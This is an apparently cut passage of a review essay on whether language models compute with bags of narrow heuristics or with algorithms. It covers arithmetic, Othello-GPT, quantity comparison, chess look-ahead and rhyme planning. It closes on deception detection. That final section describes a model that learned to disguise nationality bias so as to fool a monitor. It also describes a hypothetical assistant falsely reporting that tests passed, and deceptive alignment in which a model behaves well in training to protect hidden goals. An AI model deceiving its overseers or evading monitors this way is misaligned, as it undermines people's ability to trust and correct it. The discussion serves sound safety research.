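The two paths are compatible with the helix because its slow waves, such as the one with period 100, carry information about size, while its fast waves carry information about the last digit. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of errors in multiplication, describes earlier research on these periodic patterns, called Fourier features, that found a similar division. The MLPs used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, and the attention layers used fast waves to handle remainders.

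### One digit at a time

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that models have separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all represent a three-digit number as a single token. They ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguish between pairs of digits at one position. For example, a neuron belongs to the units circuit if it responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, which both involve 7 + 1, and differently to other pairs of final digits.

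Patching tests whether each circuit controls only its own digit. For example, the model runs on 347 + 231 (578), but the neurons in the units circuit get their activations from 261 + 512 (773). If the circuit controls only the last digit, the model should answer 573. In Llama3-8B, patching produced the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units circuit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were between 44 and 54% in OLMo 2 7B, but only between 15 and 33.5% in Llama3-70B.

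These rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried seven cut-offs for including a neuron and reported the best result for each circuit. The separation between digits is also imperfect. In Llama3-8B, patching the units circuit raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but also raised that of an answer with both the tens and units changed by 11 points.

None of these problems involved carrying. The researchers then patched the units circuit with activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The answer shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but the old tens digit, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. The units circuit therefore doesn't seem to pass on the carry, so some other part of the model must handle it. Adding digit by digit without that part is not a complete algorithm for addition.

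The digit circuits are also much larger than the sets of neurons in other studies. Together they include, on average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama3-8B, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5%. Unlike Nikankin and colleagues, Baeumel and colleagues included every neuron whose activation varied enough with the digits, whether or not it had much effect on the answer. This could also explain why they found that addition and subtraction share at most a fifth of their top 100 neurons, while Nikankin and colleagues found that different operators share more than half.

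Gemma 2 9B, by comparison, reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, 70 to 90% of its late MLP neurons were sensitive to that position. A group of neurons for the tens appeared in only a few layers, possibly to check for a carry, and no neurons qualified for the units. The way a model stores numbers therefore affects how much of the sum it has to work out at once.

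Researchers have also found digit-by-digit addition in small networks trained to add. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a one-layer transformer processed the digits in parallel streams and did badly on one rare type of problem. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) later trained a model with no failures they knew of, and they could verify its whole procedure, including the edge cases. No account of a large language model in this section has been verified nearly as thoroughly.

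### How remainders and a rough size determine a sum

Several imprecise facts can together determine a number exactly. Suppose we know only that a sum is odd and divisible by 5. It could be 5, 15, 25 and so on. If we also know that it lies between 88 and 97, it must be 95, because any ten consecutive numbers contain only one that ends in 5. The range can be wider if we also know that the sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The candidates are then 5, 35, 65, 95, 125 and so on, and any 30 consecutive numbers contain only one of them.

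Remainders can sometimes identify a number without the range. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two divisors share a factor greater than 1, each whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the product of the divisors has a unique combination of remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximate version of this theorem to unite several accounts of small networks. Earlier researchers had named Nanda and colleagues' procedure the Clock and discovered a different one, the Pizza, which averages the two operands' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. Both can occur in the same network, which suggested that networks have no common method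 for modular addition.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the small rules are pieces of an algorithm. They trained networks with one to four layers and found that the response of each first-layer neuron follows a wave as either operand increases. In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron whose wave has 11 cycles over the 66 numbers repeats every six numbers, so it can fire on numbers that leave a remainder of 5, 0 or 1 when divided by 6. If the network adds modulo 67, the same wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers. The neuron then fires near regularly spaced numbers, but they no longer share exact remainders. McCracken and colleagues call the set of numbers on which such a neuron fires an approximate coset.

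Each neuron leaves many answers possible, but neurons with different frequencies narrow them down together. McCracken and colleagues prove how many frequencies $m$ are enough if the network draws them at random:

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible answers, and $\rho$ is the desired probability that the right answer's summed score exceeds every other answer's by more than $\delta m$. With a probability of 90% and a $\delta$ of 0.1, six frequencies are enough for 113 possible answers and eight are enough for 1,130, so a few waves can replace a very large table.

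### Whether the accounts conflict

The small networks can be described both as bags of heuristics and as algorithms. Each neuron follows a narrow rule that favors certain answers, and the rules' contributions add up, as in a bag of heuristics. Together the rules also form a procedure that gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, which makes it an algorithm. Showing that single neurons follow simple rules therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm.

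The same could be true of range and remainder rules in language models. A neuron that fires near the peak of a wave with period 100 would look like a range detector, and one that follows a wave with period 10 would look like a detector for the last digit. Baeumel and colleagues similarly argue that a neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may belong to the circuit for the units digit, because such numbers end in 4 or 9, and that a neuron for results between 200 and 290 may belong to the circuit for the hundreds digit.

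They checked this in Llama3-8B, the main model in Nikankin and colleagues' study, by inspecting the 20 highest-ranked neurons per circuit in each of ten layers. They found a neuron in the units circuit that responds to even results and one in the hundreds circuit that responds to results between 900 and 999. They report that the type of rule usually matched the circuit, but they give no count and call the analysis preliminary.

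Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found fit these accounts poorly. The subtraction neuron for results divisible by 8 can't depend on a single digit. A combination of a line and waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 can't pick out the multiples of 8 up to 999 either, since 8 and 208 are multiples of 8 but 108 is not. A base-10 method therefore can't account for all of the rules, though this doesn't refute the helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted mainly to additions of numbers below 100.

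McCracken and colleagues suggest that researchers disagreed about small networks partly because they described the networks at different levels. They cite the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Two networks can use the same procedure but implement it with different parts. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) also treat interpretations as relative to a chosen level. They cite a finding that one circuit can fit several algorithms and that several circuits can fit the same algorithm.

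A bag of heuristics and a rotation algorithm can describe a model at different levels, but that doesn't make the two accounts interchangeable. Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent only if every model that fits one also fits the other, and these two don't meet that standard. The program for divisibility by 6 in the first section is a bag of heuristics, but it wrongly rejects 78, so its rules are not pieces of a correct algorithm. To claim that a language model uses an algorithm, researchers have to show how the rules fit together and that the combination works on all inputs of a stated kind.

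### Evidence that could separate them

An algorithm should keep working on numbers that were rare or absent in training, as long as the model can represent them. Small networks pass this test, because they learn to answer pairs that researchers left out of the training data. The evidence on language models is less clear. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three of their models did worse on larger numbers, even below 100, and that GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100. Both a bag of heuristics with too few rules for large numbers and a rotation procedure with noisy angles would produce such failures.

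The pattern of errors could be more informative. Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 by rotation, and each of the four circles scores every candidate answer by the cosine of its angular distance from 95. If the circles count equally, the right answer gets a total of 4, 94 and 96 get 1.1 each, and 85 and 105 get 3.8 each, so errors of exactly ten would be much more likely than errors of one. But a model with separate paths for size and last digit would also make errors of ten if it misjudged the size.

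If the correct sum is 95, a model that adds digit by digit and loses the carry would answer 85, not 105. It would make such errors only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. A bag of unrelated rules would fail on the numbers its rules cover badly, and its errors would have no typical size.

*Close enough?* reports that researchers could predict a model's accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer follows sine waves. This correlation supports the wave-based accounts, but a model with many well-matched rules might also produce cleaner waves.

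A third test is whether a short description can replace the rules without much loss, as it should if they are pieces of an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons of small networks with fitted waves and often kept 100% accuracy. The corresponding test in GPT-J kept roughly 75% of the performance, and even that took a flexible formula. With 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, the formula can fit many kinds of neuron, including some range detectors that have nothing to do with rotation.

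Nikankin and colleagues tested their rules by removing neurons, which doesn't show how well a model would perform if idealized rules replaced the neurons. Their labels also overlap. For example, one neuron in layer 30 is labeled as a detector both for the result 5 and for results from 4 to 6, so the number of labels doesn't reliably show how many separate rules there are.

A computation is also easier to locate when it has a short description. Addition in GPT-J involves thousands of neurons, each with a small effect. But in some of the later layers, a helix with nine components represents the sum at the last position, and patching it in works better than patching in a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. By searching for this helix instead of examining neurons one at a time, researchers would find a single compact pattern that the earlier neurons produce and the later ones use.

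## How far the account extends beyond arithmetic

Researchers disagree about whether the small rules behind arithmetic form an algorithm, and they have the same disagreement about other tasks. A network trained on the board game Othello seems to work out the state of the board with many narrow rules, and language models seem to compare lengths and weights with a few rough cues. But a chess network represents moves two turns ahead, and a language model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. A bag of independent rules explains these two results less easily.

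### How Othello-GPT works out the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change owner, so who owns a square can depend on the whole game so far.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on random sequences of legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Its only input is the list of moves, yet linear probes can read from layer 6 whether each square is blank, belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). When researchers edit the activations so that the probes read a different board, the network predicts moves that are legal on that board, so it uses its representation of the board to make predictions. *Revisiting the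 Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, also learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), an interim report, takes up the separate question of how the network computes the board. The report's best guess is that the network adds up many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. Under one such rule, if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

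*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the case study behind this example, traces the rule through the first two layers, numbered 0 and 1:

- Neuron 260 in layer 0 fires when the latest move is A4, which pushes neuron 421 in layer 1 to fire.
- Neuron 421 writes "theirs" for B4, C4 and D4 into the residual stream.
- Neuron 377 in layer 0 blocks neuron 421 if B4 is still blank.
- If an earlier move filled B4, three attention heads carry that information forward and keep neuron 377 from firing, so neuron 421 is free to fire.

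The rule is often right because a disc on A4 often traps the discs next to it. But the rule doesn't test whether they were trapped, and the disc on A4 might have flipped discs along a diagonal instead. In a set of 50 games, neuron 421 fired on A4 in 44 and, as the rule requires, did not fire in the six where B4 or C4 was blank. In 37 of the 44, B4 and C4 both belonged to the opponent. In the other seven, at least one of them belonged to the player about to move, and the neuron pushed the board representation the wrong way. The probes showed the right owner again by layer 4 at the latest, so other parts of the network corrected the mistake.

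This is a heuristic in the strict sense, and a small one. In the case study, it accounts for an estimated 20 to 25% of one square's shift towards "theirs" between the two layers, at one move. Two other neurons that push squares in the same line towards "theirs" also contributed. These figures come from tracing what each neuron adds, not from removing neurons, and a single example can't show that the rest of the board works the same way. The probes do show the network's estimate for many squares rising and falling from layer to layer, as one would expect if imperfect rules kept overriding each other.

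### How Othello-GPT finds legal moves

Once the network has a board, it has to find the legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The researchers looked for neurons that fire when any of a group of patterns for one move is present. They scored each neuron by F1, which combines how often a pattern is there when the neuron fires with how often the neuron fires when a pattern is there. A perfect detector scores 1. Over 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, and those in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that respond to patterns for several moves.

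These neurons are very unlike the rule for A4, because each one detects, almost without error, a condition sufficient to make a move legal. If such neurons covered all 1,036 patterns, they would be a complete test of legality, provided the network's representation of the board was correct. The network also contains looser rules. For example, some neurons fire according only to how many moves the players have made, which helps a little because corners and edges are rarely playable early in the game.

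Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5% and changed the probability of other moves by 0.03%. The effect is specific to the right square but small, perhaps because several neurons detect the same pattern. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%, so the neurons there suppress legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that the last layer may lower the probability of moves that earlier layers favored too strongly, because the training games consist of random moves and the best prediction therefore gives every legal move the same probability. A researcher who ablated only last-layer neurons could wrongly conclude that pattern neurons in every layer suppress legal moves.

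### Whether a better algorithm was available

An eight-layer transformer can't keep track of an Othello game as a person would, by updating the board after every move. If it finishes computing the board after move 20 at layer 5, only later layers can read that result at move 21, so it finishes the next board later still. It would run out of layers within a few moves, and a game can have 60. One commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* therefore doubted that a more algorithmic solution would fit into a network of this shape. The network has to work out each board from earlier results that are only partly computed, and rules that are probably right may be the best available method.

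If so, Othello-GPT is weak evidence that training tends to produce heuristics rather than algorithms, because the model may have been unable to implement an algorithm. A chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, would remove this particular limit.

Another commenter questioned whether the two can be told apart by looking at neurons. A short program that checks legal moves with a few loops carries out a long series of local checks when it runs. If a network carries out the same checks in parallel, only the checks are visible. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. By that standard the pattern neurons look fairly algorithmic, since one sentence about trapped lines generates all 1,036 patterns. The rule for A4 does worse because it leaves out the disc at the far end of the line, which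 determines whether the move is legal.

The interim report itself does not rule out that the network also learned a compact algorithm. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, found mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics account. The network's size is another reason for caution, because 25 million parameters for a simple game leave room for thousands of special cases. A smaller network might have to learn a more compact method.

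### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Comparing quantities with units is closer to ordinary language than arithmetic is. To decide whether 110 cm is more than 1.2 m, a model could convert both to meters and compare 1.1 with 1.2. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) argue that models instead rely mainly on which number is larger and which unit is larger.

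They measured how close a comparison is by its margin. For the quantities $r_1u_1$ and $r_2u_2$, where $s(u)$ is the size of a unit, the margin is

$$M = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s(u_1) - \log s(u_2)).$$

The first bracket is the number difference and the second is the unit difference. The left quantity is larger if $M$ is positive. With logarithms to base 10, three comparisons look like this:

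| Comparison | Number difference | Unit difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m or 1.2 cm | +1.96 | +2 | +3.96 |
| 5 cm or 1.2 m | +0.62 | −2 | −1.38 |
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | +1.96 | −2 | −0.04 |

Both cues favor the left side in the first comparison. They conflict in the other two, and in the last they almost cancel out. Sasaki and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on metric and imperial units of length and mass. The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero.

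A model that converted units with some noise would also become less accurate in close cases, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that a model uses heuristics. The researchers therefore tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other, using a weighted sum of different cues. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the exact margin explained 69% of the variance in this preference across all comparisons, while the signs of the two differences, which record only which number and which unit is larger, explained 82%. When the margin was between −0.2 and 0.2, so that one quantity was at most about 1.6 times the other, the exact margin explained 2% and the two signs explained 76%.

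The 2% figure makes exact conversion look worse than it should. The researchers fitted one straight line to margins of every size, and that line predicts almost no preference when the margin is near zero. Even a model that converted the units perfectly would not fit the line if it then chose firmly. The form of the cues also matters, since the same number and unit differences explained only 6% of the variance in close cases when the researchers entered their exact sizes instead of their signs.

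The 76% is harder to explain away. Metric units of length differ by a factor of at least ten, so in a close comparison with two different units, the larger number always goes with the smaller unit. The two signs then show only which side has the larger unit, which doesn't help determine the right answer. If they still predict the model's preference, the model must consistently favor one of the cues. Some of the 76% will come from pairs with the same unit, where the sign of the number difference gives the right answer.

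The researchers also intervened on the activations. They used distributed alignment search to learn one set of directions that carries the number difference and another that carries the unit difference. They then ran the model on one comparison, but replaced its activations along the first set with those from a second comparison and along the other set with those from a third. For example, the number difference might come from "110 cm or 1.2 m" (+1.96) and the unit difference from a pair with equal units (0). The sum is positive, so the model should choose the left quantity. Its answers matched such predictions more often than when the researchers searched for directions carrying the two converted quantities, or the four original numbers and units. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, the first point where all the necessary input is available.

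This experiment supports the claim that the model represents the two differences, but it doesn't show that the model combines them crudely. The researchers' prediction rule adds the exact differences, and that sum is the margin, so a model that followed the rule would compare quantities perfectly without converting them. The evidence for a heuristic therefore comes from the model's errors, not from the intervention. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may miss interactions between cues, and that their intervention does not fully identify the components that do the computing. The results support rough cues over exact conversion alone, but several mechanisms remain possible.

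### Looking ahead in chess

A chess player can judge a position by familiar patterns or work out what will happen after each move. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally looks ahead with a separate search program, which uses a neural network to evaluate positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network learned to look ahead by itself, with the search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so a researcher can examine the information it represents about a particular square.

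The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the first move by looking ahead, its choice should depend on information about h4, where the rook lands on the third move.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, so the difference was unlikely to involve obvious patterns. They then copied the activation for one square from the altered position into the original. In layer 10, doing this for the target square of the third move lowered the odds of the right first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. They also patched each of the other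 squares, except the one they had altered and the target of the first move. The largest effect among these was less than a third as large, measured in log odds.

The researchers also found a route by which the information could reach the first move. One attention head in the twelfth layer often copies information from the target of the third move to the target of the first. They set that connection to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million attention entries. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

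Other heads specialize in how particular pieces move, attending to the squares a knight, bishop or rook could reach. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from its target square, so the network could not use information about what a rook there would do. Blocking the matching heads for each piece in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network reached only 15% for the move's target square.

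The interventions strengthen the probe's evidence by showing that the network's present choice depends on its representation of a future move. But Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* (2024), a post that defends the view that networks consist of heuristics, raises the possibility that the network has memorized sequences of moves that often occur together, and that the head only links the parts of a known sequence.

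### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote a second line that ended in "a starving rabbit". Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme.

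The researchers intervened in three ways:

- They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model then wrote a different beginning, one that led up to "habit".
- They suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one token at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.
- They added features for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

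In one poem, the model originally followed a line about moonlight with a line ending in "peaceful night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote about a meadow and ended the line with "verdant green". The new line didn't rhyme, but it was a sensible sentence built around "green".

The first intervention is stronger evidence than the other two because the researchers removed something the model had activated by itself, and the words before the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme. An independent rule that favors rhyming words at the end of a line would not explain the change in the earlier words. The mechanism is also easy to locate in this couplet, since it sits at one token and involves a few recognizable features.

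How often the model plans is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or their dictionary may have lacked the right features. They also estimate that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

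Planning and shortcuts can coexist. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas activate first and then help produce "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changes the answer to "Sacramento". These steps have a fixed order, which a bag of heuristics lacks, but Lindsey and colleagues found a more direct shortcut active at the same time.

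### Whether heuristics are all there is

Some people take the results on arithmetic and Othello as evidence about neural networks in general. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* makes the strong claim that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of everything a network computes, and that more powerful networks will mostly have more heuristics and better ways of combining them. A heuristic here is any simple, local function a network has learned, such as "if the text mentions Michael Jordan, write 'basketball player'". On this view, networks handle new situations by combining familiar heuristics in new ways.

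This idea is broader than the one Nikankin and colleagues applied to arithmetic. Their heuristics add up without a fixed order, while the heuristics here can feed into one another from layer to layer. With enough layers, simple functions can be combined into any algorithm, just as a computer is built from logic gates. The post accepts this and calls it the theory's greatest weakness, because a bag of unlimited size is consistent with anything a network might do. It therefore relies on a narrower claim, that people will be able to understand the resulting explanations. That claim could be false, since a diagram of a million logic gates doesn't tell a reader what the program does, even though each gate is easy to understand.

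The post also allows for search or planning in a model made of heuristics. If the chess network's look-ahead turned out to consist of hundreds of small rules about rooks and knights, the network would still be planning, because its first move would depend on a representation of its third.

Published examples will also overrepresent simple rules, because a neuron that fires on results between 150 and 180 is easier to recognize than a complicated procedure spread across many layers. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* acknowledges this bias in its own evidence.

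Whether a model relies on a bag of heuristics therefore has to be judged task by task, even within a single model. Narrow, fallible rules help Othello-GPT work out who owns a square, but its detectors for legal moves come close to a complete test. When language models compare quantities, rough cues predict their preferences in close cases better than exact conversion does, although the components involved are unknown. In difficult chess puzzles and some rhyming couplets, a representation of a later move or word influences the model's current choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds with rough estimates and memorized sums, but it can also pick the last word of a line in advance and write towards it.

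## Does the finding about arithmetic carry over to deception?

The case for expecting deception to work like arithmetic has four premises:

1. Language models solve some tasks by adding up many narrow rules.
2. Training can shape misleading behavior in the same way.
3. If it does, no single part of the model needs to represent deception.
4. A search for a part that represents deception can then fail in a model that deceives.

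Even if all four hold, they show only that a model could deceive in this way, not that any model does.

### Testing the premises

There is good evidence, at least for arithmetic, that models solve some tasks with many narrow rules. But a model can use such rules for one task and plan ahead in another, so the argument also depends on models using such rules for deception. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* makes the strong claim that networks consist entirely of heuristics. If so, deception must also come from heuristics, but heuristics in this broad sense could still produce a single variable that tracks deception.

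Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue more generally that large models, like the weather, can't be explained part by part because countless weak connections produce their behavior. They cite a 2023 analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers found a group of neurons involved in one task, but these neurons did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Other parts of the model must therefore have been involved too. Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend looking for concepts, but in patterns of activity across many neurons. Such a pattern can be compact even when no single neuron matters much.

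Whether training can shape misleading behavior through narrow rules depends on the kind of behavior. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt three levels of deception from research on animals:

- Passive deception doesn't respond to circumstances. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a predator is near.
- Conditioned deception responds to circumstances, but as a reflex or a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining opens the door.
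- Tactical deception depends on the effect it will have on someone's mind. A poker player bluffs because the opponent may believe the bluff and fold.

Narrow rules can easily produce conditioned deception. For example, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. A harder case is a model that summarized loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Its training rewarded decisions that favored certain nationalities but penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups more critically, which fooled the monitor. It might have planned this concealment, but Smith and colleagues guess that it learned a reflex, because the training task was so narrow.

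Strategic deception, as defined in the first section, belongs to the tactical level. A bag of heuristics could imitate it within limits. Suppose a programming assistant adds one point to the score of the false answer "all tests passed" for each of three cues: the log shows a failure, the user hasn't opened the log, and the user has said that a failure would stop the work. It gives that answer only when the score reaches three. Its output then depends on the facts, the listener and the consequences. But if it recognizes each cue by a particular phrase, this dependence disappears when a user makes the same point in other words.

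A dog that keeps whining at a clearly skeptical owner is probably acting out of habit. Researchers can test a model in a similar way by changing what the user knows and seeing whether the model's answer changes. A model with more heuristics would pass more of these tests, so the boundary between habit and strategy depends partly on how many new circumstances the behavior adjusts to.

The premise about training is weakest for the most sophisticated examples of deception that Smith and colleagues knew of in 2025, which relied on reasoning that the model wrote out. If a model writes that a true report would stop the work and then gives a false report, the written plan connects the steps, even if narrow rules help produce each sentence.

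The claim that no part needs to represent deception has more support. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) compares goals in AI systems with evolutionary fitness. Many animals behave as if they were trying to pass on their genes, but nothing inside them needs to represent that goal, because many separate behaviors together achieve it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies the same reasoning to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect goals its developers don't share. It warns that checking neurons one at a time would miss deceptive alignment, which lies in how the model's components interact.

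But even without a part for deception, a model that deceives strategically has to carry information about the facts, the listener and the consequences, and researchers might find a recognizable representation of each. Many small contributions can also add up to a compact pattern, as they do in the helix in GPT-J.

A search for a part that handles deception can therefore fail because there is no such part or because the search misses it. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labeled "deception" seldom activated when models lied in a game, but this may only mean that the labels were wrong. A detector could also succeed without finding a part for deception, by picking up something that usually accompanies it. Smith and colleagues compare this to questioning a human suspect, where signs of stress can give a liar away even though stress isn't part of lying and some people lie without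 it. Such a detector would miss deception that occurs without the signal.

### How beliefs and mechanisms could be related

A researcher who understood a model's circuits might still not know whether the model was deceiving anyone. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) attribute this to a gap between two kinds of description. They published the post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, on February 7, 2025.

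An intentional description treats a system as having beliefs and desires. For example, someone might explain the false report by saying that the assistant believes the tests failed and wants the work to continue. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance and justifies it by how well it predicts behavior. An algorithmic description explains how the system produces its output, for example by identifying which attention head copies the test result and which neurons raise the logit of "passed".

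Deception is an intentional description, because a deceiver acts on a belief about what someone else will think. Interpretability research mostly produces algorithmic descriptions. A detector based on mechanisms therefore needs a link between the two, and Angelou and Smith describe four forms that the link could take:

- **Simple correspondence.** One variable in the network matches the intentional state. The refusal direction is an example, because reading that direction shows whether the model is about to refuse.
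- **Decomposition into simpler states.** No variable matches deception, but deception consists of simpler states, and these match variables or divide further.
- **Redundant representations.** The network represents the same thing in several ways. It might use a different mechanism for each phrasing of a question, or keep several mechanisms that can replace one another.
- **Emergence with no compact description.** The state arises from the activity of the whole system, and no description much shorter than the system itself predicts it.

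The arithmetic results are compatible with two possibilities. If the rules are parts of a rotation procedure, a compact helix corresponds to the sum. If the rules are unrelated, the shortest accurate description may be a long list of them.

Angelou and Smith's working hypothesis is that strategic deception is made up of separate abilities. They list five that it probably needs: modeling the world, modeling oneself, modeling the user, pursuing a goal over a long time, and reasoning out of the overseer's sight. Several of these occur in ordinary conversations, so a researcher can study, for example, how a model represents a user's knowledge without waiting for the model to deceive someone.

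A chess program that relies on search illustrates emergence. It considers a move, the possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on, and prefers move A to move B because the positions after A turn out better. We can reasonably say that the program knows A is the better move, but if this knowledge comes from a search 200 moves deep, no single variable contains the reason. Smith's earlier essay uses AlphaZero, which combines search with a neural network, and notes two limits to the example: the network does represent some facts about the strength of a position, and some variable has to record the final choice, though not the reasons for it.

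Smith and colleagues extend the example to a recurring tactic. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it can attack. A chess program may play discovered attacks so often that its opponents learn to expect them, yet have no feature for them, because it finds each one through a separate search. Deception could work the same way. A model that compared possible replies by their consequences might choose a false one because of how the listener would react to it. The model would then have chosen to deceive even though no part of it labeled the reply as deceptive.

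Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model. The example shows that a system can behave regularly without a part dedicated to that regularity, but it isn't evidence that language models work this way. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied did look ahead, and its representation of the third move was easy to locate.

### Why partial answers may be enough

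Angelou and Smith write that looking for an algorithmic counterpart to deception might be a category mistake, like touring the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asking where the university is. eggsyntax, a safety researcher who commented on the post, considered this too strong, arguing that some algorithm must produce the state, even if that algorithm is the whole network. Any more specific answer would be useful, eggsyntax added, such as learning that the state depends on only one half of the network. Smith replied that they hardly disagreed, and that he meant researchers shouldn't assume every important state has something like a refusal direction.

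eggsyntax also proposed a way around the problem. If a model's belief in a fact has a simple correspondence, researchers could build a detector for cases where the model believes the fact but states the opposite. This would catch all intentional lies. Strategic deception is a kind of intentional lying, so a model that never triggered the detector would not be deceiving strategically.

Smith doubted several steps of this plan. A simple correspondence may exist for "Paris is the capital of France" but not for "this safeguard is adequate", which the model would have to judge on the spot. The detector would also need a way to match each sentence to the right belief. A model can also mislead people without lying, for example by telling them what they want to hear without keeping track of whether it is true. And the detector would miss a misleading statement that is true and that the model believes,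 such as "the new tests ran without errors" from an assistant that leaves out the two old tests that failed.

Another commenter predicted that many halfway solutions would be very useful in practice. One of the post's authors then conceded that a supervised probe for one undesirable behavior might not require solving the general problem. But the author added that someone still has to decide which training examples count as lies, and a lie requires a belief. So although the probe avoids the need to explain the mechanism, labeling its examples still depends on describing the model as having beliefs.

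### Three hypotheses about how a model deceives

The ways of relating beliefs to mechanisms suggest three hypotheses about strategic deception in language models.

**A shared mechanism.** All of a model's strategic deception may pass through the same mechanism, whether the model is hiding a failed test or bluffing in a negotiation. In the simplest case, one feature has to activate whenever the model deceives. The mechanism could also be a network of many parts, provided the same ones are involved each time. Two recent studies report results that suggest a shared mechanism. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes ten linked deception features, two of them central, and *The Point of No Return* (2026) reports that patching fewer than 10% of attention heads suppresses deception even in held-out environments.

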